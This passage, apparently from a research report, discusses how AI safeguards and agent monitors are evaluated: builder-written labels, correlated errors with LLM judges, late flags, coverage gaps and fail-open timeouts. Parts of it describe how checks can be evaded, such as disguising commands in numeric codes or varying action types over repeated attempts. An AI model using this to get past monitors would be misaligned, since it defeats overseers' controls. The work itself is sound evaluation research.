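The denominator is the share of all cases labelled "harmful", and the numerator is the share labelled "harmful" that the safeguard also flags, again out of all cases. If *e* is zero, the formula reduces to *r*, as in the middle column of numbers above. Otherwise measured recall is a weighted average of *r* and *f*, with the weight on *r* equal to the share of "harmful" labels that are correct. A decent safeguard has a much higher *r* than *f*, so independent labelling errors of this kind lower its measured recall.

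Storey and colleagues also consider a second reference test for typhoid, which is right for 85 per cent of infected patients and 85 per cent of uninfected patients. If a fifth of the patients are infected, only 59 per cent of its positive results are correct. Measured against this reference, a new test with a true recall of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 10 per cent appears to have a recall of 51 per cent.

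Labelling errors lower measured recall more as harm becomes rarer. Suppose a filter has a recall of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and one case in 100 is harmful. If labellers recognise every harmful case but wrongly mark 1 per cent of the benign ones as harmful, about half of all "harmful" labels will be wrong and measured recall will drop to 48 per cent. Low measured recall on live traffic can therefore come from careless labelling instead of a poor filter.

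The formula fails when the safeguard and the labellers tend to make mistakes on the same cases. When *e* is zero, measured recall becomes *r* + *c*/*s*, where *c* is the covariance, among truly harmful cases, between a flag from the safeguard and a "harmful" label. In the table's last column, 80 per cent of truly harmful cases are both flagged and labelled "harmful". If flags and labels were independent, this would be 0.80 × 0.85, or 68 per cent. So *c* is 0.12, and measured recall is 0.80 + 0.12/0.85, or 94 per cent.

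Calculating *c* requires the true answers as well as the safeguard's decisions and the labels. Medical researchers have several methods for correcting scores for imperfect labels, but all those tested in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* performed poorly when the errors were dependent. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), methods that estimate language models' error rates without known answers usually assume independent errors, and they fail when models share mistakes.

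The assumption that label errors are independent of the filter's errors is a strong one even when the builder plays no part in the labelling, because veiled requests are hard for both people and filters. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, warns that this assumption often fails, especially when the classifier and the labels are based on the same process. In one simulation, Foody scored a classifier no better than a coin toss against labels that were wrong in 30 per cent of cases, all of which the classifier also got wrong. On those assumptions, the classifier agrees with the labels 80 per cent of the time.

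Correlated errors also bias comparisons between safeguards, which can otherwise be reliable even when many labels are wrong. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found in medical simulations that an imperfect reference often causes only limited bias in the difference between two tests. The bias was strong only when one test's errors correlated closely with those of the reference and the other's did not. This may well happen when a builder uses its own team's labels to compare its filter with competitors' filters.

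### What agreement between labellers shows

Builders often support their labels by reporting how often two people agreed. Raw agreement can mislead when most cases are benign, because two people who nearly always say "benign" will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two people label 100 cases and each marks ten as harmful, but only five of these are the same cases. They agree on those five and on 85 benign ones, or 90 per cent of the total. If each had chosen ten harmful cases at random, they would have agreed on average on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 of the cases, or 82 per cent. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

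*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports a slightly higher kappa, 0.48, for two researchers who agreed on only 66.5 per cent of items. They chose among three answers (the first text is better, the second is better, or a tie), so they would have agreed by chance on only about 35 per cent.

A low kappa is a sign that the guideline is unclear or the labellers are careless. A high kappa shows that they apply the guideline consistently, but they can still be wrong, because kappa counts a shared mistake as agreement. People who share a guideline, a training session and an employer can also share a mistake. For example, two members of the shop's team who follow the refund guideline will both mark the card thief's request as benign, and their kappa could be 1.

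Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) checked a model's labels against people's in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, a framework that tests whether AI agents stay within their authority during a task, for example whether an agent closes a building permit while a fire inspection is still pending. The language model GPT-5.4 reads the record of each run, or trajectory, and labels it safe or unsafe. Four students with a background in AI, working in two pairs, labelled 160 trajectories without seeing the model's verdicts. The two members of a pair agreed on 128 of the 160 trajectories (80 per cent), and 250 of the students' 320 individual labels (78.1 per cent) matched the model's.

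So the model disagreed with a person about as often as another person did. On the 32 trajectories where the two people disagreed, the model had to match one of them, which accounts for 32 of the 250 matches behind the 78.1 per cent figure. On the 128 where they agreed, the model gave the same label in 109 cases and the opposite one in 19, or 15 per cent. In those 19 cases both people had reached the same answer independently, although Jia and colleagues treat the model's disagreements with people as borderline cases.

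The students' labels are also an imperfect standard. Each student spent two hours on the task, which comes to about 90 seconds per trajectory if the pairs split the work evenly. They also received a short description of the safety boundary in each scenario, so they checked whether the model had applied the researchers' boundary correctly, not whether the boundary was in the right place.

### Labels written by language models

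In that study, GPT-5.4 judged the runs, wrote most of the scenarios from examples by human experts, and played the person who puts pressure on the agent. If it fails to recognise some kind of unsafe behaviour, it may neither write scenarios that provoke that behaviour nor label it as unsafe. Three other models judged the same runs, and most pairs of judges agreed on more than 85 per cent of them. This agreement is some evidence against errors peculiar to GPT-5.4, but not against errors that language models share.

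*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model's answers as the answer key for other models, on questions with known answers. Each judging model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The overstatement was largest for models from the judge's own provider or family. Judges understated the accuracy of models better than themselves. A small filter that gets its test labels from a larger model of the same family will therefore tend to get a score that is too high.

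Awuni and colleagues measured family bias, the tendency of a model to favour answers from its own family, in four families of openly available models. Judges chose the better of two answers, and no judge saw answers it had written itself. A strong family deserves more votes, so the researchers compared how much support each family's answers got from its own judge and from the other three. Support from the family's own judge was 6.7 percentage points higher on average, and between 3.4 and 8.4 points higher in each of the four families. Adjusting for human opinions of the answers did not reduce the effect. Familiarity seems to explain part of it, because judges can predict text from their own family more easily, and adjusting for this shrank the effect by 61 per cent.

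Training data can also create a relationship between a model and its judge. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examined whether judges favoured "student" models trained on text from a model related to the judge. On the study's own scale, the bias was 19.3 per cent when the text came from a model derived from the judge and the training instructions were the same. It was 8.9 per cent when the judge and the model that wrote the text were different models in the same series, and 2.8 per cent when they belonged to different series in the same family. Builders often train filters on generated examples, as Astroware did for HaloGuard, so a filter can be related to its labeller even if the two models have different names.

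In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' identities removed only about 8 per cent of this bias. But *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children and the only source here on safety grading, found no strong tendency for judges to favour models from their own family. The tested models' relative results also stayed much the same under different grading methods, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge that agreed least with people, graded alone.

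All of these studies concern judgements of models' answers. None measures how much a filter's recall rises when a related model writes the "harmful" and "benign" labels, so the 6.7 points don't estimate that rise, although the studies make it likely that there is one. An unrelated judge may also help less than a builder would hope. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper, specialised kind of judge and found that the two kinds made errors on the same cases and agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Problems with the human labels may partly explain this, since the study could not separate the effects of shared training from those of unstated conventions or disagreement among the human raters.

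### AgentTrust and "self-refereeing"

Yang (2026) openly discusses the builder's problem in *AgentTrust*. AgentTrust is a permission check that compares each command an AI agent proposes with 170 rules, then allows it, allows it with a warning, blocks it or refers it for review. Yang, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, also labelled the 300 cases in its main test corpus, using a written rubric that covers whether the action can be undone, how far it reaches beyond the current project and whether it touches passwords or keys. AgentTrust's verdict matched the label in 95.0 per cent of these cases.

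Yang writes that when the same people develop a safeguard and its benchmark, "the benchmark implicitly encodes the system's strengths". Yang calls this self-refereeing and describes three measures against it.

The first measure concerns four rules that recognise made-up attacker addresses such as evil.com, which appear in the test cases. Yang keeps these rules out of the product and reports the score without them as the main result. Including them would raise accuracy by two unearned points, to 97.0 per cent. The measure does not affect the overlap between the rubric and the other 170 rules. The rubric defines secrets by a list of file types and names. Three of those names, the standard credential files of common cloud and network tools, also appear in Yang's description of the rules. A project file called notes.txt is on neither list, even if someone has saved a password in it. The rubric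 would label reading that file harmless and the rules would probably allow it too, so the test would miss the mistake, as with the refund guideline.

The second measure is a further corpus of 630 cases, covering programming languages and tools that the first one left out. Yang wrote it after freezing a version of the rules, which is a clear improvement on the 300 cases, since those had guided the rules' development. But whenever a new case exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the case in the test. Yang acknowledges that the resulting accuracy, reported as 96.7 per cent in one place and 95.4 in another, does not come from unseen cases. The frozen rules' score before any patches would be more informative. The paper also calls this corpus independent, although Yang both built AgentTrust and wrote the cases. About 95 of the cases disguise a dangerous command, for example by writing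 it in numeric codes, and AgentTrust has nine methods for undoing disguises. Without them, its false-negative rate on the 630 cases rises from 6.4 to 15.7 per cent. This shows that the methods work on the disguises Yang thought of, but an attacker may think of others.

The third measure is to publish every case and label and invite people to dispute them. This is the most promising of the three because outsiders could find errors that the labels and the rules share, but it only helps if someone checks the cases. Yang recommends that outside annotators relabel a sample, and expects a kappa above 0.7 but has not measured it. If the annotators use Yang's rubric, a high kappa will mainly show that the rubric is clear, and they will pass the notes.txt case too. Giving them only the general policy and letting them decide what is dangerous would reveal more.

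The labels matter most where Yang compares AgentTrust with other systems. Yang asked DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, to judge the same 300 commands, and it scored 82.3 per cent, 12.7 points below AgentTrust. Yang found that DeepSeek-V3 tends to flag routine but less common commands, such as copying files to a staging server (a machine for trying out software before release), and plausibly attributes this to caution when context is missing. But the labels determine whether flagging such a command counts as a mistake, and they come from AgentTrust's builder. Until people outside the project have labelled those commands, nobody can tell how much of the 12.7-point gap is a real difference.

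## What comparisons of builders' and outsiders' evaluations have found

If builders' involvement inflates scores, outsiders who test the same product should tend to get lower scores. The best evidence on this comes from forensic psychology and medicine, and only part of it concerns labels.

### Violence-risk tools and their designers

Prisons and psychiatric hospitals use violence-risk tools to judge how likely a person is to offend again. An assessor rates the person on factors such as criminal history. "Actuarial" tools use a fixed formula to turn the ratings into a category of low, moderate or high risk, while "structured judgement" tools leave the assessor to weigh the factors and choose the category. Designers can earn money from manuals, training and work as expert witnesses, so they have a financial interest in their tools getting good results.

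Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, compared designers' own studies of nine common tools with studies by other researchers. They collected data on 30,165 people in 104 samples, 31 per cent of whom offended during an average follow-up of four and a half years. Their measure of accuracy was the diagnostic odds ratio:

diagnostic odds ratio = (true positives / false negatives) / (false positives / true negatives).

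The first fraction is the odds that the tool flags someone who goes on to offend, and the second is the odds that it flags someone who does not. A ratio of 1 means the tool does no better than chance. For the hypothetical filter that caught 180 of 200 harmful cases and wrongly flagged 40 of 800 benign ones, the ratio is 171.

The ratio was 6.22 in studies by the tools' designers and 3.08 in independent studies. At a false-positive rate of 30 per cent, a tool with a ratio of 6.22 would identify about 73 per cent of future offenders, and one with a ratio of 3.08 would identify about 57 per cent. The table also shows narrower and broader versions of the comparison. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if authorship had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

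| Comparison | Designers' studies | Independent studies | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 6.22 | 3.08 | 0.02 |
| Actuarial tools only | 5.38 | 2.56 | 0.11 |
| Structured judgement tools only | 8.60 | 5.07 | 0.26 |
| All tools, with translators counted as designers | 4.45 | 3.04 | 0.13 |

All four of these differences point the same way, but only the first is statistically significant, partly because designers' studies supplied just 12 of the 104 samples. When Singh and colleagues adjusted for the type of offence, the ethnic make-up of the sample and the average age, the p-value rose to 0.08. The estimated effect became less certain but did not shrink.

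The result also depends on who counts as flagged. The main analysis counted people at moderate or high risk. Counting only those at high risk reduced the designers' advantage to a factor of about 1.4, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31).

The two groups of studies also covered different mixes of tools. Three of the nine tools, which account for 37 of the 92 independent samples, do not appear in the designers' studies. One of them is the Psychopathy Checklist, which its author designed to measure personality rather than to predict violence. There were too few designers' studies to compare results tool by tool, so part of the gap may reflect which tools each group tested.

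### Whether designers use their tools better

Designers can reply that they get better results because they know the manual, train their assessors carefully and don't improvise. Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who helped to design two of the nine tools, made this argument in a 2010 article, "Allegiance or fidelity?". Singh and colleagues recount that an earlier review had found an authorship effect in three tools, including those two. Harris, Rice and Quinsey reanalysed the studies of their own tools and found similar accuracy whoever had carried out the studies, but they reported no statistical test of the difference.

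Singh and colleagues checked whether fidelity explained their result, but neither assessors' training nor the agreement between assessors accounted for the gap. The check was weak because training was reported for only 37 of the 104 samples and a measure of agreement for only 56. The researchers also suggest that designers may leave disappointing results unpublished.

Other evidence makes the fidelity argument plausible. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* (Räz, 2022) examines a tool that courts and prisons use in Switzerland and Germany. A pilot study by a team that included the tool's developers found "excellent" agreement between assessors, while a small independent study found low to medium agreement. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement between assessors (kappa) of 0.76 to 0.93 when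 researchers used such tools, but 0.47 to 0.80 in one of the two studies of everyday use.

Even if fidelity explains the whole gap, a hospital with ordinary staff and training should expect results closer to the independent figure. Fidelity probably matters less for AI safeguards, because a filter applies its rules the same way whoever tests it. Setup can still differ, though, and an outsider who chooses a poor threshold, or doesn't give a permission check the conversation it needs, will get an unfairly low score.

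The study by Singh and colleagues provides little evidence about labelling. In 69 of the 104 samples, the outcome was an arrest, a charge or a conviction, so the police and the courts decided who had offended. The designers chose the people to study and ran the analysis but mostly didn't supply the labels. The gap between designers' and outsiders' results is therefore an effect of who evaluates a tool, and we can't use it to estimate how much a score rises when the builder also writes the labels.

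### Assessors who know which treatment a patient had

Medical trials offer closer evidence on labels. In a trial of a new wound dressing, an assessor decides whether each wound has healed, much as a labeller decides whether a request is harmful. Unlike a blinded assessor, an unblinded assessor knows which dressing the patient had and may hope that the new one works.

Some clinical trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 such trials with usable data on 4,391 patients. For each trial, they calculated one odds ratio from the blinded assessors' verdicts and another from the unblinded assessors' verdicts, dividing the odds of a bad outcome with the new treatment by the odds without it. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors',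 so unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 36 per cent, with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 57 per cent.

A few changed verdicts can cause a bias this large. Suppose blinded assessors find 40 unhealed wounds among 100 treated patients and 50 among 100 others, an odds ratio of 0.67. If unblinded assessors count ten more of the treated patients as healed and change nothing else, the ratio falls to 0.43, a drop about as large as the average exaggeration in the review. In the median trial, reclassifying 3 per cent of patients would have removed the difference between the two sets of assessors.

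Unblinded assessors recorded fewer bad outcomes than blinded assessors did, by 35 per cent among patients who had received the new treatment and by 18 per cent in the comparison group. Like the correlated errors that raise a safeguard's score, their errors mostly favoured the product being tested. The usual agreement statistics would not have revealed this pattern. Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78 per cent of patients in the median trial, about as often as the pairs of students who labelled agents' runs for Jia and colleagues.

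Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues later reviewed 66 trials with 9,451 patients and found an average exaggeration of 29 per cent. It was larger in industry-funded trials and in trials of non-drug treatments.

Labeller independence includes both not knowing things that could sway the verdict and being separate from the builder. These reviews test only the first. Hróbjartsson and colleagues also scored how involved each unblinded assessor was in the trial, as a rough measure of personal preference for a good result, and found no significant link with the size of the bias (p = 0.60), though with 21 trials they could easily have missed one. Still, their result suggests that hiding information from labellers may be worthwhile even when the labellers have no stake in the product.

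### Why a larger study found no average effect

*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) seems to contradict this. The study, known as MetaBLIND, covered 1,153 trials in 142 meta-analyses, each of which pooled trials of the same question. Where outcomes depended on an observer's judgement, trials with unblinded observers gave almost the same results as trials with blinded ones. The average ratio was 1.01 (95 per cent interval 0.86 to 1.18). Hróbjartsson was an author of both studies.

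The main difference is that the 2012 review compared two verdicts on the same patients, whereas MetaBLIND compared separate trials. Trials that blind their observers differ from other trials in many ways. For example, they had three times the odds of properly concealing which treatment the next recruit would get. Such differences can create an apparent effect of blinding or hide a real one. If unblinded trials also recorded outcomes more carelessly, the extra random errors would make treatments look less effective, which could cancel out the observers' optimism. The researchers adjusted for several of these differences one at a time, but they say others may remain.

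The two studies also covered different kinds of trial. Fifteen of the 21 trials in the 2012 review tested surgery or another procedure, and most of them had highly subjective outcomes. About two thirds of the MetaBLIND trials tested drugs. Unblinded observers could distort results badly in some kinds of trial and hardly at all in most others. MetaBLIND's interval includes an average exaggeration of up to 14 per cent, so an average of 36 per cent is unlikely for medical trials in general.

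Both findings can therefore be right. For safeguards, the comparison on the same patients is more relevant, because the question is how a score would change if somebody else labelled the same cases. It is also stronger evidence. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a systematic review, concludes with moderate certainty from comparisons within trials that unblinded assessors "probably" lead to overestimates. Its evidence from comparisons between trials points the same way, but with low certainty. Moustgaard and colleagues themselves recommend that trials keep blinding their assessors until somebody repeats their study.

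### The Epic sepsis alarm

In one well-known case, outside researchers testing a predictive AI model got a much lower score than its builder had, and the two sides had used different labels. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released an alarm that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic's fact sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested the alarm on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

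Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use to charge for treatment, while the Michigan team used clinical signs of when sepsis began. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team said that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis, but called a definition based on billing codes alone imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The team also left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened, since these were too late to help.

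Epic's labels and its alarm may both have missed sepsis that doctors didn't recognise. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, note that the first version used antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, and a hospital is likely to bill for sepsis only if a doctor has recognised it. If nobody recognised a patient's sepsis, the alarm would lack an important input and the patient would probably have no billing code for sepsis. If the alarm then failed to go off, the test would count that as correct. Wong and colleagues list the inputs, the labels and poor performance at new hospitals as possible reasons for the discrepancy, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

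The 0.63 figure is only one outside result. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range.

Epic released a second version in 2022, trained on a clinical definition called Sepsis-3. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, also using Sepsis-3. They found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, while Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. The builder's and outsiders' results now broadly agree, which suggests that an outside test need not produce a lower score. Precision was still low, with only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients having sepsis at a threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases.

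The new test was not completely independent of Epic or of the alarm. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if there was no blood count yet. This removed 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, so the builder still influenced which cases counted. Doctors could also see the alerts, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a Sepsis-3 label, which makes the alert more likely to be scored as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, though they found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the hospitals switched to the new version.

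In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by running the second version without showing clinicians its scores. They then compared its scores for 198,494 hospital visits with each of three sets of labels.

| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Visits labelled as sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
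| SEP-1 | Reports on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

Changing only the labels moved the AUC by nine points. The model did not score highest on the definition it was trained on, so a builder's own definition may not give the highest score on every measure. But a company that chose among these definitions after seeing the results could report an AUC of 0.94 instead of 0.85 without improving the model. All three sets of labels came from fixed rules applied to patient records, so the study shows the effect of changing the definition but not of changing the people who apply it.

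### What builders know that outsiders don't

Builders have good reasons to label cases themselves, since they know the policy and have usually spent months on the cases it handles badly. At the shop with the refund agent, a refund to a different card may look like fraud to an outsider, but an employee knows the shop allows it when a customer's old card has expired. An outsider who labels such refunds as harmful will make a good permission check seem to miss fraud. A lower score from outsiders therefore does not prove that the builder's score was inflated.

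A study of self-driving software shows how much labellers depend on guidance. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) relabelled 151 difficult traffic scenes from a public dataset by the company Waymo, which already had a scoring system based on human ratings of possible paths through each scene. The new labellers instead judged whether the software's path added a danger that an expert driver's path did not have. They found such a danger in 40 per cent of the cases that scored highest under Waymo's system.

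Three of the five people who labelled the scenes were researchers on the project. The researchers agreed with one another on about 79 per cent of scenes (kappa 0.71). The two outsiders were less consistent and had trouble working out how a car was moving from a path drawn on a camera image. Some disagreements among labellers also came from missed details, such as a car drifting onto the double yellow centre lines.

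Two of the three researchers on the project were at first about as inconsistent in their labels as the outsiders. Only the third knew the full list of dangers and the reasoning behind the labels. The other two improved considerably once the guidance included more examples. Sun and colleagues had no time to train the outsiders in the same way, and they caution against concluding from the outsiders' results that non-researchers can't label reliably. The two researchers' improvement suggests that training would help.

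But training labellers can also pass on the builder's mistakes, since the added examples showed them which risks the project wanted counted. A builder could reduce this problem by giving outsiders the facts but not its own judgments. The shop could explain how its refunds work and which exceptions it allows, then let the outsiders decide which requests are improper.

### An experiment that would isolate labeller independence

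None of these studies compares a safeguard's score under its builder's labels with its score under outsiders' labels. A fairly simple experiment could do this. A tester would run one version of a safeguard once on a fixed set of cases and record its decisions. The builder's staff would then label the cases while seeing each decision, and outsiders would label the same cases without seeing the decisions. Because both scores would be based on the same cases and decisions, any difference between them would have to come from the labels.

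With only two groups, though, nobody could tell whether the difference came from working for the builder or from seeing the decisions. Four groups would separate these causes:

| | Sees the safeguard's decision | Does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Builder's staff | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Outsiders | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Comparing groups 2 and 4 shows the effect of being separate from the builder, and comparing groups 3 and 4 shows how seeing the safeguard's decisions affects outsiders. The tester can randomly assign who sees the decisions, but not who works for the builder. All four groups should therefore get the same written policy and background facts, so that outsiders don't differ merely because they know less. Seeing a decision may also help a labeller notice a real danger. The tester could separate this useful information from undue influence by showing the opposite decision on randomly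 chosen cases and counting how often labellers follow it.

Labelling errors by the builder's staff could raise a safeguard's score substantially and still be hard to detect. Suppose 200 of 1,000 cases are harmful and the safeguard catches 160 of them, a recall of 80 per cent. If the staff wrongly mark ten of the 40 missed cases as benign, measured recall rises to about 84 per cent, although the staff still agree with perfectly accurate outsiders on 99 per cent of cases. Ordinary disagreement between people could hide an effect of ten cases, so several people in each group should label every case. They should also label many cases that the safeguard let pass, because any errors the staff share with the safeguard would be there.

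If the two groups label cases differently, finding out which was right requires answers from another source for some of those cases, such as a bank's later investigation of refund requests. If outsiders mark more of the missed requests as fraud and the bank's findings support them, the builder's labels inflated the score. If the findings support the builder's staff, the outsiders probably misunderstood how the shop handles refunds.

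## From a classifier's score to the behaviour of the whole system

Even with correct labels and well-chosen cases, a safeguard's recall is only one part of what decides how much harm the whole system prevents.

### From a harmful event to a prevented harm

Before a safeguard prevents a harm, the harmful event has to reach it, and the safeguard has to flag the event at the threshold in use. The flag then has to lead to some action, and the action has to come in time. If effective response is the share of flagged harmful events that a person or a program stops in time, then

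share of harm prevented = coverage × recall × effective response.

Suppose the shop's agent can pay customers by card refund or by gift voucher, and its monitor reads only the card refunds. The monitor alerts an employee, who can cancel a refund until the bank has processed it. The table shows what happens to 1,000 improper payouts (the numbers are invented).

| Stage | Payouts remaining | Lost at this stage |
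|---|---|---|
| All improper payouts | 1,000 | |
| Reach the monitor | 800 | 200 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 720 | 80 |
| Cancelled in time | 648 | 72 |

The system prevents 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 of the harm, or about 65 per cent. A component test measures only the middle step, which accounts for 80 of the 352 payouts that get through. Halving the monitor's misses would raise the figure to 68 per cent. Connecting the voucher tool to the monitor instead would raise it to 81 per cent, provided the monitor worked as well on vouchers as it does on card refunds.

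Each factor has to be estimated for the events that remain after the previous stage. Recall should therefore be measured on the kinds of event that reach the monitor, at the threshold the shop uses. Coverage is often the hardest factor to estimate, because an event that bypasses the safeguard does not appear in the safeguard's log. Some gaps in coverage are deliberate, such as the file edits that Claude Code's permission check allows without running its classifier.

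### Flags that come too late

*STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) measured how often monitors flag an agent's unsafe behaviour in time to prevent harm. The StepSafe monitor reads an agent's task, access rules and earlier actions, and decides before each new action whether to let the agent continue, ask a question or stop. The researchers ran two versions of it and 12 other monitors on recorded runs from public benchmarks. For each unsafe run, a language model had marked the last action at which an intervention would still help.

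Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a general content filter, flagged 43.7 per cent of the unsafe runs but only 24.4 per cent in time, so nearly half of its correct flags came too late for prevention. For 12 of the 14 monitors, though, the two percentages differed by at most 2.3 points.

Lateness may be a bigger problem in practice than these results suggest. The benchmark runs were short, and every monitor could judge each action before it ran. A monitor that reads logs once an hour, or an employee who reads alerts the next morning, would be too late in many more cases.

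A monitor can also avoid being late by flagging most runs, including safe ones. One monitor, ShieldAgent, failed to intervene in time in only 4.7 per cent of unsafe runs, but it flagged 65.3 per cent of safe ones. The larger version of StepSafe failed to intervene in time in 21.7 per cent of unsafe runs and flagged about 25 per cent of safe ones.

There is reason for some caution about the timing labels, because GPT-5.6 Luna, which wrote them, also labelled StepSafe's training data and was one of the monitors tested. StepSafe could have learned Luna's mistakes about when a harm becomes unavoidable. Gu and colleagues ranked the monitors with and without the timing requirement, and the two rankings were almost identical. The ranking without it uses the benchmarks' own labels, so any shared mistakes about timing probably had little effect on the order of the monitors.

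### From single actions to whole sessions

A permission check judges one action at a time, but an agent may take hundreds of actions in a session. If the check wrongly flags a share *f* of benign actions and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* benign actions is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

The table uses a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent per action.

| Benign actions in the session | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one |
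|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 200 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 98% |

A rate that looks negligible in a test of single commands would therefore interrupt more than half of all 200-action sessions. A similar calculation is possible for StepSafe, whose smaller version flagged 20 per cent of safe runs. If those runs had about seven actions each, the average in its training data, and mistakes were independent, the false-positive rate would be about 3 per cent per action. At that rate, half of all sessions would have a false alarm within 22 actions.

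Misses also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a check catches 90 per cent of harmful actions and an agent makes ten independent attempts at one, the chance that at least one attempt gets past the check is 65 per cent. A harm that takes several suspicious steps is easier to catch. If there are five such steps and the check has an independent 50 per cent chance of catching each, it will flag at least one in 97 per cent of cases, although a flag on the fifth step may come too late.

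These calculations fail when mistakes depend on one another, as they usually do within a session. Suppose the check wrongly flags uses of one unfamiliar tool, and one session in ten uses that tool. If each of those sessions has eight false alarms and the others have none, the average is still 0.8 per session, but only one session in ten is interrupted. However the false alarms are distributed, the chance of at least one can't exceed the expected number, so in a 200-action session it is at most 80 per cent.

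Dependence between errors changes the figure for misses even more. If the check always catches nine kinds of harmful action in ten and never catches the tenth, an agent that repeats the same action ten times still has only a 10 per cent chance of success, compared with 65 per cent if misses were independent. An agent that tries a different kind of action each time will do better than 10 per cent. The per-action rate is the same in each case, so a builder who wants to know how often users will be interrupted has to test whole sessions of realistic length.

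### When the safeguard gives no answer

Sometimes a safeguard returns no decision because it has crashed, the network is slow or the input takes too long to read. The builder has to choose in advance whether the system then lets the action run (fails open) or blocks it (fails closed). If the shop's permission check goes down and the system fails open, coverage drops to zero until somebody repairs the check. If it fails closed, honest customers can't get refunds either. The shop could mix the two by letting the agent look up orders during an outage but not pay out money.

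The same choice affects how a tester should count timeouts (cases in which no decision arrives within the allowed time). Suppose a test has 200 harmful and 800 benign cases, and 5 per cent of each group times out. Among the rest, the check catches 171 of the 190 harmful cases and wrongly flags 38 of the 760 benign ones.

| What happens to timeouts | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| The tester leaves them out | 90% | 5% |
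| The action runs | 85.5% | 4.75% |
| The system blocks the action | 90.5% | 9.75% |

A tester who excludes timeouts still gets 90 and 5 per cent, which match neither version of the live system. Failing closed nearly doubles the false-positive rate here. Timeouts may also be more common in long sessions, which take longer to read and give an agent more chances to do damage.

Averages can make outages look harmless. A check that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. If the system fails open and those hours all fall on one busy day, the shop has no check on that day's refunds, even though its average coverage for the year hardly changes.

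### Why recordings cannot answer back

As with the commands that Claude Code's check refuses, a recording can't show what an agent would do after a safeguard stops it. If a monitor blocks the third step of a ten-step recording, the last seven steps no longer count as evidence, because they followed from an action the monitor would have prevented.

Gu and colleagues deal with this by scoring only the first intervention in each run. They call the share of safe runs without an alarm "utility", and they acknowledge that it measures the absence of an alarm, not the completion of a live task. A safe run in which the agent never finishes its task still counts towards utility if the monitor raises no alarm, while one in which the agent recovers from a false alarm within seconds and completes the task does not.

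StepSafe's questions are especially hard to score on a recording. If the monitor pauses the agent to ask a question but rates the risk below 50 out of 100, the test counts this as no alarm, even though a real user would have to stop and answer. The answer might also settle whether the action is safe, but the recording doesn't include it because nobody asked the question.

The figures for prevented harm have a similar weakness, because an alarm counts as a success if it comes before the last preventable action, regardless of what the agent would have done next. This matters less for a content filter that blocks a single message and ends the conversation, because the recording then leaves out very little.

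### What driving research found

Research on self-driving software has directly compared tests on recordings with interactive tests. In a test on recordings (open-loop), the model proposes how to drive at each moment, but the recorded car follows its original route regardless. In an interactive test (closed-loop), usually run in a simulator, the model controls the car, so its decisions affect what it faces next. This evidence concerns driving models, not safeguards, but test sets for safeguards lack the same feedback.

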